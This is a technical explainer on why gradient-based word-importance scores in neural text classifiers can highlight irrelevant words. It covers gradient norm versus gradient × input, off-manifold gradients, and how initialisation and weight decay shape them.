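# Why large input gradients can point to irrelevant words in text classifiers, and how far off-manifold gradients explain it

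## How input gradients are turned into word importance scores

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into a fixed set of categories. People use text classifiers to filter spam, file news by topic, spot malicious scripts, and tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones (sentiment analysis). Most text classifiers today are neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Training tunes these weights on labelled examples. People can't tell by reading the weights why the network called a particular review negative.

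A feature attribution method takes a model and a single input and returns one number per input feature, meant to express how much that feature mattered for the prediction (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). In text, the features are words, and the numbers are usually shown as coloured highlights. One of the oldest and least compute-intensive methods takes the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to each word and treats the words with the largest gradients as the most important. Sometimes those words have no visible bearing on the prediction. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (Melamed and Caruana, 2023) proposed that much of the gradient points in directions in which the training data never vary, so its size there has little to do with the task.

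### From a review to a probability

A classifier might label reviews such as "I hate the movie" as positive or negative. A preprocessing step splits the text into words (in most current models, into tokens, which are words or fragments of words) and looks each one up in a fixed vocabulary. The network's first layer holds an embedding for each vocabulary entry, which is a vector of $p$ numbers that represents the word. Training usually adjusts these numbers along with the other weights. With $p = 60$, the four words of this review become a table of 4 rows and 60 columns. In general, a text of $n$ words becomes an $n \times p$ table $x$, whose $j$-th row $x_j$ is the embedding of the $j$-th word.

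Real inputs are much bigger. Melamed and Caruana used IMDB, a standard collection of 50,000 film reviews labelled by sentiment. They clipped or padded every review to 500 words and represented each word with 64 numbers, so each review entered their network as 32,000 numbers.

The later layers combine the rows. A recurrent network, such as the widely used LSTM, goes through the words in order and updates a running summary. A convolutional network slides a window over a few neighbouring words at a time. In a transformer, the design behind BERT and today's large language models, each position can draw on the others directly. All of them finish with a logit, the classifier's raw score for a class, which can be any real number. In the two-class case the sigmoid function turns the logit $f$ into a probability:

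$$P = \sigma(f) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-f}}$$

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a logit of 2 gives about 0.88, and a logit of −2 gives about 0.12. With more classes, the softmax function converts all the logits into probabilities. Below, $f(x)$ is the logit of the class being explained, here "negative".

### A gradient is a list of sensitivities

The short review is encoded as 240 numbers, one of which is the seventh coordinate of the embedding of "hate". If we raise that coordinate by a tiny amount $h$ and hold the others fixed, the logit changes by roughly $h$ times a constant, the partial derivative of the logit with respect to that coordinate. If the derivative is 3, raising the coordinate by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.03. The gradient is the list of these derivatives, one for each input number.

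*Interpretation of Prediction Models Using the Input Gradient* (Hechtlinger, 2016) explains the idea through linear regression, where the derivative with respect to a variable is that variable's coefficient, which statisticians have long read as a measure of influence. A regression coefficient is the same for every input, but a neural network's derivatives change from one review to the next, so each gradient describes the network only close to the review it was computed for.

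Backpropagation, the algorithm also used in training, computes all the derivatives in a single backward pass. Estimating them by slightly changing the input numbers one at a time would take tens of thousands of runs for a long IMDB review. This efficiency explains much of the appeal of using gradients as importance scores.

The result has the same shape as the input, an $n \times p$ table of derivatives. Cutting it into rows gives one word gradient per word:

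$$g_j = \left( \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{j1}}, \dots, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{jp}} \right)$$

The derivatives are with respect to embeddings because words are discrete, so a word like "hate" can't be changed by a small amount. This also makes a word gradient hard to interpret, because there is generally no word at the point in embedding space it points to. Melamed and Caruana give this as the reason analysts usually ignore the gradient's direction and look at its length.

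### Two ways to get one number per word

The gradient norm is that length:

$$\|g_j\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{p} \left( \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{jk}} \right)^2}$$

The score is never negative, so a large value can belong to a word that pushes towards the class or away from it. The idea comes from image recognition, where *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) ranked pixels by the size of the derivative of the class score and called the result a saliency map. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015) applied the technique to word embeddings, at first as a heatmap with one cell per coordinate.

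Researchers have reduced the gradient's coordinates to a single score in several ways. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value among a pixel's colour channels. For text, *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016) used the squared L2 norm, which ranks words in the same order as the norm itself. Others sum the absolute values (the L1 norm), which can rank words slightly differently. Averaging the derivatives is a more drastic choice, because positive and negative values cancel. Below, "gradient norm" means the L2 norm unless otherwise stated.

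The second common score is gradient × input, the dot product of the word gradient and the word's embedding:

$$g_j \cdot x_j = \sum_{k=1}^{p} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{jk}} \, x_{jk}$$

This score has a sign. Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014), in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, arrived at it by asking for a derivative with respect to the word instead of its embedding. Their derivation amounts to giving each position a switch $z_j$ that equals 1 when the word is present, so that the network receives $z_j x_j$. By the chain rule, the derivative of the output with respect to the switch is $g_j \cdot x_j$. (They differentiated the training loss and took the absolute value, so their own version was unsigned.)

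*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) interprets gradient × input in the way most people now do, as a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero. If the network is treated as linear between the embedding of word $j$ and the zero vector, replacing the embedding with zeros lowers the logit by $g_j \cdot x_j$. This estimate is exact for a linear model. For any other model, as *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) explains, the error is a term built from the second derivatives, which measure how much the function curves between the two points.

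The example below shows how much the two scores can differ. The numbers are invented, each embedding has two coordinates, and the output is the logit for "negative".

| Word | Embedding | Word gradient | Gradient norm | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | (0.2, 0.1) | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| hate | (1.0, −0.5) | (1.2, −0.9) | 1.5 | 1.65 |
| the | (0.3, 0.4) | (1.6, −1.2) | 2.0 | 0.00 |
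| movie | (0.5, 0.1) | (−0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 | −0.22 |

The gradient norm ranks "the" first. Gradient × input gives "the" a score of zero, because its gradient is perpendicular to its embedding, and ranks "hate" first by a wide margin. The two methods can also disagree on real classifiers. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a film-review sentence in which the token "eastwood" gets the highest score from the gradient norm and the lowest from gradient × input, for the same BERT model and the same prediction. A developer would learn little from these two scores about whether the model relies on actors' names.

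The gradient can be taken of either the logit, or class score, or the probability, and the choice often matters little. Simonyan and colleagues used the class score because a class's probability can rise just because the scores of other classes fall. In a two-class network with a single logit, however, the gradient of the probability equals the gradient of the logit multiplied by $\sigma(f)(1 - \sigma(f))$. This factor is the same for every word in the review, so it rescales the words' scores without changing their order. Consistent with this, Bastings and colleagues tried both versions on two-class tasks and found no large difference for either score. With three or more classes, the gradient of the probability mixes the gradients of several logits, so the order can change.

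Both scores are still commonly used. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) includes them as common techniques in a comparison on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) uses both as baselines for explaining Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on film reviews and other material. For large language models, the output is typically the logit or log-probability of a particular next token, and the scores are calculated the same way.

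### What "important" can mean

Readers can take a highlighted word to be important in at least three senses. The first is that the output is sensitive to the word, so small changes to its embedding would change the logit a lot. The gradient norm measures this directly. The second is that the output would be different without the word. Removing a word is a large change, so gradient × input only approximates its effect. The third is that a person asked to justify the label would point to the word, which neither formula measures.

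The second sense is ambiguous because there are many ways to take a word out of a sentence, and the choice can change how important the remaining words appear. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) illustrates this with the review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a classifier scores at 0.78 for positive, against 0.50 for an empty input. Deleting everything except "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives a score of 0.72, so those two words preserve 79 percent of the full review's gain over the empty input. Replacing the other words with words from other reviews instead gives 0.61, or 39 percent of the gain.

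Researchers distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how well it reflects what the model relies on, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that evaluations must keep the two separate and that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness, because people who could tell how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with its help, because the more plausible highlights would accompany correct answers, but none of the highlights would show how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg also think it futile to demand perfect faithfulness, and propose treating faithfulness as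 a matter of degree that may vary with the model, the task and even the individual input.

Measuring that degree is still an unsolved problem. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the available tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and can give different results. Plausibility is a poor substitute for these tests. Basu and Chakraborty studied three language models on a dataset of sentence pairs in which people had marked the words that justify the label. They compared how much each explanation overlapped with the human marks and how well it did on their faithfulness test. The correlation was below 0.04 in absolute value for every model. About 400 examples per model were enough to rule out a strong correlation, though not a weak one.

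In one of the earliest experiments with word gradients, the gradients gave an unfaithful account of a network's prediction. Li and colleagues fed "I hate the movie" to three networks, and all three had their largest gradients on "hate". For "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the simplest of the three, a plain recurrent network, correctly predicted "very negative", but its large gradients were on the second clause. Given "though the plot is interesting" alone, the same network confidently predicted "positive". The negative prediction must therefore have come from the first clause, even though its words had small gradients. This follows from the network's outputs, without any assumption about which words should matter. Hechtlinger found a milder oddity in a convolutional network for IMDB reviews. In the phrase "ape was outstanding", the word with the largest gradient was "ape",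 probably because the network processed it in one window with the two words after it.

Melamed and Caruana ranked the words of one scathing film review by gradient norm. The top words were neutral even in context, although the review was full of openly negative phrases. Calling those words neutral is a judgement about how plausible they look to a person as evidence of sentiment, and it doesn't show whether the network used them. Either the network did rely on them, or gradient norm is a bad guide to what it relied on.

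## What a gradient norm measures and what it leaves out

The gradient norm measures how sensitive the logit is to small changes in a word's embedding, but editing the text may not be able to produce those changes. Replacing a word swaps its embedding for one of a limited number of others, and the steepest direction may not lead to any of them.

### The steepest direction in embedding space

Suppose we add a small vector $v$ to the embedding of word $j$ and leave the other words alone. To first order, the logit changes by the dot product of the word gradient and the step:

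$$\Delta f \approx g_j \cdot v = \|g_j\|_2 \, \|v\|_2 \cos\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the gradient and the step. A cosine is never larger than 1 in absolute value, so

$$|g_j \cdot v| \le \|g_j\|_2 \, \|v\|_2$$

This is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The two sides are equal only when the step points along the gradient or directly against it. The gradient norm is therefore the largest first-order change in the logit per unit of distance, over all directions in embedding space. If embeddings have 64 coordinates, 63 independent directions are perpendicular to the gradient, and a small step in any of them has no first-order effect on the logit.

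Researchers sometimes treat the gradient norm as more than part of an upper bound on how much the output can change. Liu and Chu (2026) studied why large language models respond differently to prompts that mean the same thing in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*. They used the inequality to bound the change in the next token's log-probability by the gradient norm times the distance between the two prompts' internal representations. Within each of four model families, models with a higher average bound also tended to be more sensitive to rewording, so an upper bound can be informative. However, each family had only two or three models, and the bound includes the distance between representations, which the gradient norm alone does not. Liu and Chu also describe the norm as a representation's "overall contribution" to the log-probability. The bound doesn't support that description, because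 it limits how much the output could change and doesn't measure how much the input contributed.

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, call what the gradient norm measures "sensitivity" and what gradient × input measures "saliency". A network can be sensitive at a position where the word contributed little, because the contribution also depends on the word's embedding.

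### Swapping and removing words

A slight change to an image's pixels gives another plausible image, but Harbecke (2021) points out in *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* that this isn't true of text. The vocabulary is finite and inputs have a maximum length, so there are finitely many possible texts, and each has a small neighbourhood in embedding space that contains no other text. A gradient describes the network inside that neighbourhood, where it will never receive any other input. Harbecke concludes that gradient-based explanations of text classifiers lack a theoretical justification, but accepts that a network's local behaviour sometimes indicates its behaviour further away.

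The change that matters for text is the replacement of a word with embedding $e$ by a word with embedding $e'$. This moves the input by $e' - e$, so the first-order estimate of its effect is

$$\Delta f \approx g_j \cdot (e' - e)$$

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used this kind of estimate to find edits that make a classifier misclassify text. They worked mainly with characters and estimated the change in the training loss instead of the logit. They represented each character by a vector with a 1 in that character's place and zeros elsewhere. Swapping character $a$ for character $b$ subtracts 1 in one place and adds 1 in another, so the estimated change is the derivative for $b$ minus the derivative for $a$. By the chain rule, this equals the dot product of the embedding gradient and $e_b - e_a$. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a 2021 survey that relates the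 technique to word-importance scores, notes that the estimate needs only one backward pass. The exact calculation would need a forward pass for every possible swap.

Ebrahimi and colleagues used these estimates to search for combinations of edits. The edits made a news-topic classifier misclassify more than 90 percent of texts, even counting only errors made with at least 90 percent confidence. This shows that a gradient can be useful well outside the tiny neighbourhood where it is exact, though not that each estimate was accurate.

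The same study has evidence that general sensitivity in embedding space differs from sensitivity to real edits. When Ebrahimi and colleagues retrained the classifier on texts with swapped characters, the attack's success rate fell from 98 to 69 percent. Retraining on perturbed embeddings, which correspond to no real text, reduced it only to 87 percent. The comparison somewhat favours the first method, since the attack also used character edits.

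Removing a word by zeroing its embedding is the special case $e' = 0$, for which the estimated fall in the logit is gradient × input. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, compared this estimate with actual removal in models for reading comprehension, sentence-pair classification and questions about images. When they repeatedly deleted the least important word, using the estimate led to the same deletions as trying every word. This supports the estimate for the lowest-ranked words but provides little evidence about the size of the scores for the highest-ranked ones.

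Removal estimates can also be added up, at least approximately. *Grad2Reward* (2026) sums gradient × input over all the tokens in a response to estimate how much a judging model's output differs from its output on all-zero embeddings. The words' squared gradient norms also add up, to the squared norm of the whole gradient, but Arras and colleagues note that this total is not directly related to the amount of evidence for the class.

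*Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approximation inside large language models to shorten their written reasoning, keeping only the important tokens. One of the two parts of its importance score estimates the effect of zeroing a token's internal representation, using the dot product of the gradient and that representation. On grade-school mathematics problems with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, training on reasoning shortened with the full score reduced accuracy by 2.4 percent on average, compared with 11.9 percent for a gradient-norm score. The method has other components, including the second part of the score and a weighting of layers, so the dot product may account for only part of the difference.

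### The part of the gradient that no swap can use

Suppose that all word embeddings lie in a flat subspace of the embedding space. (Real embeddings may do so only approximately.) Every word gradient then splits into a part inside the subspace and a part perpendicular to it:

$$g_j = g_j^{\text{on}} + g_j^{\text{off}}$$

These are the on-manifold and off-manifold gradients. Expanding the squared norm of their sum gives a cross term, $2\, g_j^{\text{on}} \cdot g_j^{\text{off}}$, which is zero because the parts are perpendicular. What remains is Pythagoras' theorem:

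$$\|g_j\|_2^2 = \|g_j^{\text{on}}\|_2^2 + \|g_j^{\text{off}}\|_2^2$$

Any off-manifold gradient therefore makes the norm larger. It has no effect on swaps, however. If $e$ and $e'$ both lie in the subspace, so does their difference, and the dot product of that difference with anything perpendicular to the subspace is zero:

$$g_j \cdot (e' - e) = g_j^{\text{on}} \cdot (e' - e)$$

The off-manifold gradient can have any length without changing the estimated effect of swapping one word in the vocabulary for any other.

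The off-manifold share of a gradient's squared norm depends partly on how many dimensions the embeddings fill. If they filled 16 of 64 dimensions and the gradient pointed in a random direction, on average three quarters of its squared norm would be off-manifold. Training could make this share larger or smaller.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, use the same split for whole inputs, and prove that for simple networks the off-manifold gradient can remain large after training. They explain why a prediction shouldn't depend on such directions. If $x$ and $y$ are both in the data subspace and $v$ is perpendicular to it, then

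$$\|x + v - y\|_2^2 = \|x - y\|_2^2 + \|v\|_2^2$$

A perpendicular step therefore takes an input further from every real example, including those of the other class. If the step changes the predicted label, it does so without making the input more like examples of the new class. The gradient can be split in the same way on a curved data manifold, with the tangent space in place of the subspace. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) applies this split to images and finds visible structure only in the tangent part.

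Melamed and Caruana likewise define the data subspace for the whole input table and then look at the gradient one word at a time. If the data is restricted only in that each embedding lies in a given subspace, splitting the whole gradient into on-manifold and off-manifold parts gives the same result as splitting each word's gradient separately. If the data is restricted further, for instance because some words never occur together, swapping a single word might produce a text outside the data subspace. The off-manifold gradient would then affect the estimate for that swap.

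### An example with three coordinates

The figures in this example are invented. Each embedding has three coordinates, and the third is 0 for every word in the vocabulary, so the data subspace is the plane of the first two. The output is the logit for "negative".

| Word | Word gradient | Gradient norm | On-manifold norm | Off-manifold norm | Swap ($e' - e$) | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
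| poor | (−2, 0, 0.5) | 2.06 | 2.00 | 0.50 | (1.5, 0.2, 0) | −3.0 |
| the | (0.1, 0, 3) | 3.00 | 0.10 | 3.00 | (0.1, 0.3, 0) | 0.01 |

The gradient norm is largest at "the", but replacing "the" raises the logit by only 0.01, while replacing "poor" lowers it by about 3.0. Nearly all of the gradient at "the" lies along the third coordinate, whose value is the same for every word.

The swaps also differ in length, about 1.51 for "poor" and 0.32 for "the", but this explains only part of the gap. Even if "the" had an alternative 1.51 away in its best direction within the data subspace, that swap would change the logit by only 0.15.

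Two networks can give identical outputs on all text and still have opposite norm rankings. Suppose we alter the network in this example so that it subtracts three times the third coordinate of every word from the logit. Those coordinates are all 0, so the output doesn't change for any possible text. But the gradient at "the" becomes (0.1, 0, 0), with norm 0.10, and the gradient at "poor" becomes (−2, 0, −2.5), with norm 3.20, so "poor" now ranks first. No experiment that only edits the text could show which ranking is right, because both networks would give the same results.

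Gradient × input has the same protection only if the zero vector also lies in the data subspace, as it does in this example. If the third coordinate of every word were 1 instead, the differences between words would stay the same, and so would every swap estimate. But gradient × input would rise by 3 for "the" and by 0.5 for "poor", because setting an embedding to zero would then move it out of the data subspace.

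Sarpong and Commey point out that attribution scores depend on the reference with which a method compares the input, and say that researchers should report which one they chose. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, use the embedding of the padding token, which fills unused space in the input, instead of the zero vector. They prefer it because it is a real embedding that the model has processed before. They estimate a token's effect as $g_j \cdot (e - e_\varnothing)$, where $e_\varnothing$ is the padding embedding. The off-manifold part of the gradient then contributes nothing to the estimate, provided the padding embedding lies in the same subspace as the others.

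### The missing sign

The gradient norm can't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it, because $g_j$ and $-g_j$ have the same norm but give every swap the opposite effect. *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (2021) describes this as a general limitation of absolute gradient values. Removing the off-manifold gradient wouldn't help, since the norm of the remaining gradient also has no sign.

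To recover a sign, we need to compare the word with something else, such as another word or the zero vector. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) keeps the sign of gradient × input to separate words that support a prediction from words that count against it.

Arras and colleagues showed this effect in a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts by topic. They compared the squared gradient norm with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the network and divides it among the words, some of which get negative shares. In a post about space, relevance propagation gave "ride" a strongly negative score for topics other than motorcycles, but the squared norm gave it a mildly positive score, as if it supported those topics.

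Arras and colleagues also took misclassified posts and deleted words in order, starting with those that scored lowest for the correct topic. With relevance propagation, accuracy rose, because the lowest-scoring words counted against the correct topic. With the squared gradient norm, the lowest-scoring words had little influence in either direction, and deleting them had less effect than deleting words at random. Arras and colleagues attribute this result partly to the squared norm's lack of a sign. The methods also differ in that relevance propagation divides up the whole class score, while a gradient describes only the effect of small changes.

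The sign doesn't help in every application. Wu and colleagues used their token scores to distribute rewards while training language models to reason, and got better results from the absolute values than from a version that used the signs. The absolute value of a swap estimate is still not a gradient norm, because it depends on a particular replacement and excludes gradient components perpendicular to that replacement.

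### When the norm and swap effects agree

The estimated effect of a swap has three factors:

$$|g_j \cdot (e' - e)| = \|g_j^{\text{on}}\|_2 \, \|e' - e\|_2 \, |\cos\phi|$$

Here $\phi$ is the angle between the on-manifold gradient and the swap. Suppose the gradients lie entirely within the data subspace and every word has alternatives at the same distance in all directions of that subspace. Then each word's largest swap effect is its gradient norm times that distance, so ranking words by gradient norm gives the same order as ranking them by largest swap effect.

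Real vocabularies can only approximate this, but a weaker guarantee is available. Suppose the gradients are on-manifold, all the alternatives we consider are between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ away, and each word has at least one alternative for which $|\cos\phi|$ is $c$ or more. A word with norm $a$ then has a largest swap effect of at least $c \, r_{\min} \, a$, and a word with norm $b$ has one of at most $r_{\max} \, b$. The first word is certain to have the larger effect if

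$$\frac{a}{b} > \frac{r_{\max}}{c \, r_{\min}}$$

If distances vary by a factor of 2 and $c$ is 0.5, a word whose gradient norm is more than 4 times another's must also have the larger swap effect. When the ratio is smaller, either word could have the larger effect.

The cosine between a swap and the gradient may be small even when no gradient is off-manifold. For a rough estimate, suppose the swaps from a word to 30,000 others pointed in random directions. With 64 coordinates, the best-aligned swap would typically have a cosine of just under 0.5 with the gradient. With 768 coordinates, as in the standard version of BERT, the cosine would be about 0.14, so the best-aligned swap would produce about a seventh of the largest change the norm allows for a swap of that length. Real embeddings are not random, so these numbers are only a rough guide to how sparse words are in a space with many dimensions.

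The set of alternatives also depends on which edits we count as reasonable. When Ebrahimi and colleagues applied their attack to words in film reviews, they allowed only replacements with a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and left very common words such as "the" alone. With these limits, one or two swaps changed the prediction for only 41 sentences, or 2 percent of those the classifier had got right. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) swaps each token for one of its nearest neighbours in embedding space and measures how the model's responses change, but one word's nearest neighbours may be much further away than another's.

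## Why training leaves large gradients in directions the data never take

A network's outputs on real text don't depend on its off-manifold gradients, so errors on the training data provide no signal for correcting them. These gradients may therefore keep the size they had before training. Melamed and colleagues formalized this observation by proving an explicit lower bound on the off-manifold gradient of a trained network.

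### Weights that stay at their starting values

A linear regression with two weights shows the effect. Suppose a model predicts $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, and $x_2$ is 0 in every training example. Then $w_2$ has no effect on any training prediction, so the derivative of the loss with respect to $w_2$ is zero and gradient descent never changes it. If $w_2$ started at a random value of 0.7, the trained model still has a derivative of 0.7 with respect to $x_2$. *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (He, Tsai and Ward, 2022) uses a regression of this kind to introduce its analysis of neural networks.

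Melamed and colleagues studied a network with one hidden layer of $m$ neurons:

$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i \, \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x)$$

The input $x$ is a vector of $d$ numbers. For text, it would be the whole embedding table written out in one line. $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$ keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with 0. Each neuron has a weight vector $w_i$, whose entries start as independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/d$. Each output weight $u_i$ is set at random to $1/\sqrt{m}$ or $-1/\sqrt{m}$ and stays fixed, so training changes only the $w_i$. The task has two classes, and all inputs lie in a data subspace of dimension $d - \ell$, which leaves $\ell$ directions perpendicular to it.

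By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss on one example with respect to $w_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial N} \, u_i \, \mathbf{1}[w_i \cdot x > 0] \; x$$

Everything in front of $x$ is a single number. Each step of gradient descent therefore changes $w_i$ by a weighted sum of training inputs, whether the step uses the whole training set or a small batch. If every input lies in the data subspace, so does every such sum. The perpendicular part of the weight vector, written $\hat{w}_i$, never changes:

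$$\hat{w}_i^{(\text{trained})} = \hat{w}_i^{(\text{start})}$$

He and colleagues had already proved this for ReLU networks of any depth with all layers trained. In such a network, the derivative of the loss with respect to a first-layer neuron's weights is still a number times the input, whatever the later layers do. They also trained a network on MNIST, a standard set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, and then altered its first-layer weights along the direction in which the images vary least. The output for a real image changed only when they also moved the image in that direction.

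There is also evidence from a network's weights as a whole. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) reports that in small networks, training barely changes the starting weights along a large set of directions in weight space. This set depends on the structure of the inputs but hardly at all on the labels, and it nearly disappears when the inputs are white-noise images, which vary in every direction.

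### How large the leftover gradient is

Take an input $x_0$ in the data subspace, and let $S$ be the set of $k$ neurons that are active on it, meaning that $w_i \cdot x_0 \ge 0$. The gradient of the output at $x_0$ is the sum of $u_i w_i$ over the active neurons. Its off-manifold part is

$$\nabla^{\text{off}} N(x_0) = \sum_{i \in S} u_i \hat{w}_i$$

The $\hat{w}_i$ still have their random starting values, and these values don't influence which neurons end up active, so this is a sum of $k$ independent Gaussian vectors. They have no influence because the $\hat{w}_i$ don't affect any output within the data subspace. With different values, the rest of training and the calculation of $w_i \cdot x_0$ would have gone the same way.

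Each coordinate of $u_i \hat{w}_i$ has variance $\frac{1}{m} \cdot \frac{1}{d}$. Adding $k$ of these vectors gives a variance of $k/(md)$ per coordinate, and there are $\ell$ perpendicular coordinates:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla^{\text{off}} N(x_0)\|_2^2 = \frac{k\ell}{md}$$

(Counting coordinates this way treats the data subspace as if it lined up with the coordinate axes. The Gaussian starting weights have no preferred direction, so rotating the subspace into that position changes nothing.)

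A sum of many independent squares rarely falls far below its mean. A standard tail bound puts the chance of falling below half the mean at no more than $e^{-\ell/16}$. With probability at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$, therefore,

$$\|\nabla^{\text{off}} N(x_0)\|_2 \ge \sqrt{\frac{k\ell}{2md}}$$

The bound depends only on the fraction of neurons that are active, $k/m$, and the fraction of directions perpendicular to the data, $\ell/d$. Adding neurons doesn't lower it if the active fraction stays the same, and neither does adding training examples from the same subspace.

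For example, suppose the input has 784 numbers, the data subspace has 28 dimensions, and half the neurons are active. Then $\ell = 756$, and the off-manifold gradient has an expected squared norm of $0.5 \times 756/784 = 0.48$ and a typical norm of 0.69. The lower bound on the norm is 0.49, and the chance of falling below it is about 3 in $10^{21}$.

To judge whether 0.69 is large, we can compare it with the on-manifold gradient, which the theorem doesn't cover. Before training, the same calculation for the 28 data directions gives a norm of about 0.13, so training would have to raise the on-manifold gradient more than fivefold to match 0.69. We can also compare step sizes with the size of the input. If the input's entries are around 1, it has length about 28, and a perpendicular step of length 7 could change the logit by about 5, to first order. Melamed and colleagues also prove that when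 $\ell$ is large enough compared with $m$, there is one perpendicular direction in which a suitably sized step flips the predicted label of any given input in the subspace with high probability.

For word importance, the randomness of the leftover gradient matters as much as its size. Suppose this network took text as input, and 48 of the 64 coordinates of each word's embedding were perpendicular to the data. The off-manifold part of each word's gradient would be a separate block of the same random sum. Its expected squared norm would be the same for "the" as for "hate", but its actual norm would vary by chance by about 10 percent from word to word. If the on-manifold gradients were much smaller, this variation would determine the ranking. It would not give one irrelevant word a much larger gradient than all the others, so for this network the theorem predicts a noisy ranking rather than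 a few extreme errors.

### Smaller starting weights and weight decay

The leftover gradient consists of starting weights, so smaller starting weights make it smaller. If the entries of $w_i$ have standard deviation $\beta$ instead of $1/\sqrt{d}$, the typical off-manifold norm is $\beta\sqrt{k\ell/m}$. In the example with 784 inputs, dividing the starting weights by 10 lowers the typical norm from 0.69 to 0.069.

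Melamed and colleagues tested this on a three-layer network, one layer deeper than their theorem covers. They used two datasets with 784 inputs: random points on a sphere within a 28-dimensional subspace, and MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions. They divided the first layer's starting weights by various factors and trained the network. Then they searched for a small change to each of 200 randomly chosen points that would alter its predicted label. With smaller starting weights, the changes had to be larger, both when the search was limited to directions perpendicular to the data subspace and when it was unrestricted. When the search stayed within the subspace, the starting weights made almost no difference. The theory predicts this pattern, although the experiment measured distances to a change of label, not gradients.

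The other remedy is L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty of $\frac{1}{2}\lambda\|w\|_2^2$ to the loss. The derivative of the penalty is $\lambda w$, so each step of size $\eta$ now subtracts $\eta\lambda\hat{w}_i$ from the perpendicular weights. Nothing else acts on them, so after $T$ steps

$$\hat{w}_i^{(T)} = (1 - \eta\lambda)^T \, \hat{w}_i^{(0)}$$

The off-manifold gradient shrinks by the same factor, which is close to $e^{-\eta\lambda T}$ when $\eta\lambda$ is small. We therefore learn little about the shrinkage from knowing that a developer used regularisation, unless we also know the product $\eta\lambda T$.

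AdamW, the main optimiser for training language models, shrinks weights in the same way, through a step called weight decay. *Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) shows that the contribution of the random starting weights falls roughly as $(1 - \eta\lambda)^T$, with $\eta$ averaged over training, and gives 0.1 as the usual value of $\lambda$. In hundreds of training runs for *Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025), the best value of $1/(\eta\lambda T)$, calculated at the peak learning rate, fell from around 1 at one token per parameter to about 0.01 at 1,000 tokens per parameter. The learning rate in these runs declined linearly to zero after a short warm-up, so its average was about half the peak. The last two rows of the table below use these results, and the first three use illustrative values.

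| Setting | $\eta\lambda T$ | Share of starting weights left |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning: $\eta$ = 0.00002, $\lambda$ = 0.01, 5,000 steps | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Small classifier: $\eta$ = 0.001, $\lambda$ = 0.01, 10,000 steps | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| Long run with large steps: $\eta$ = 0.1, $\lambda$ = 0.0005, 100,000 steps | 5 | 0.007 |
| Language model, 1 token per parameter | about 0.5 | about 0.6 |
| Language model, 1,000 tokens per parameter | about 50 | practically 0 |

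Ordinary weight decay can thus remove almost none of the leftover weights or almost all of them. Fine-tuning preserves nearly all of the weights in the unused directions, but these come from pretraining, so they may no longer be random.

When He and colleagues increased the regularisation strength $\lambda$ in a ReLU network, its output varied less off the data subspace, but its training and test losses both rose.

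### Longer training and the dimension gap

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, dispute that leftover weights are the main cause of off-manifold sensitivity. They rely on an earlier theorem about networks that continue training indefinitely after fitting their data. In the limit, each neuron's weight vector points along a combination of training inputs, so it has no part perpendicular to the data subspace. They conclude that the perpendicular weights converge to zero, and that the effect found by Melamed and colleagues comes from stopping training early and starting with large weights.

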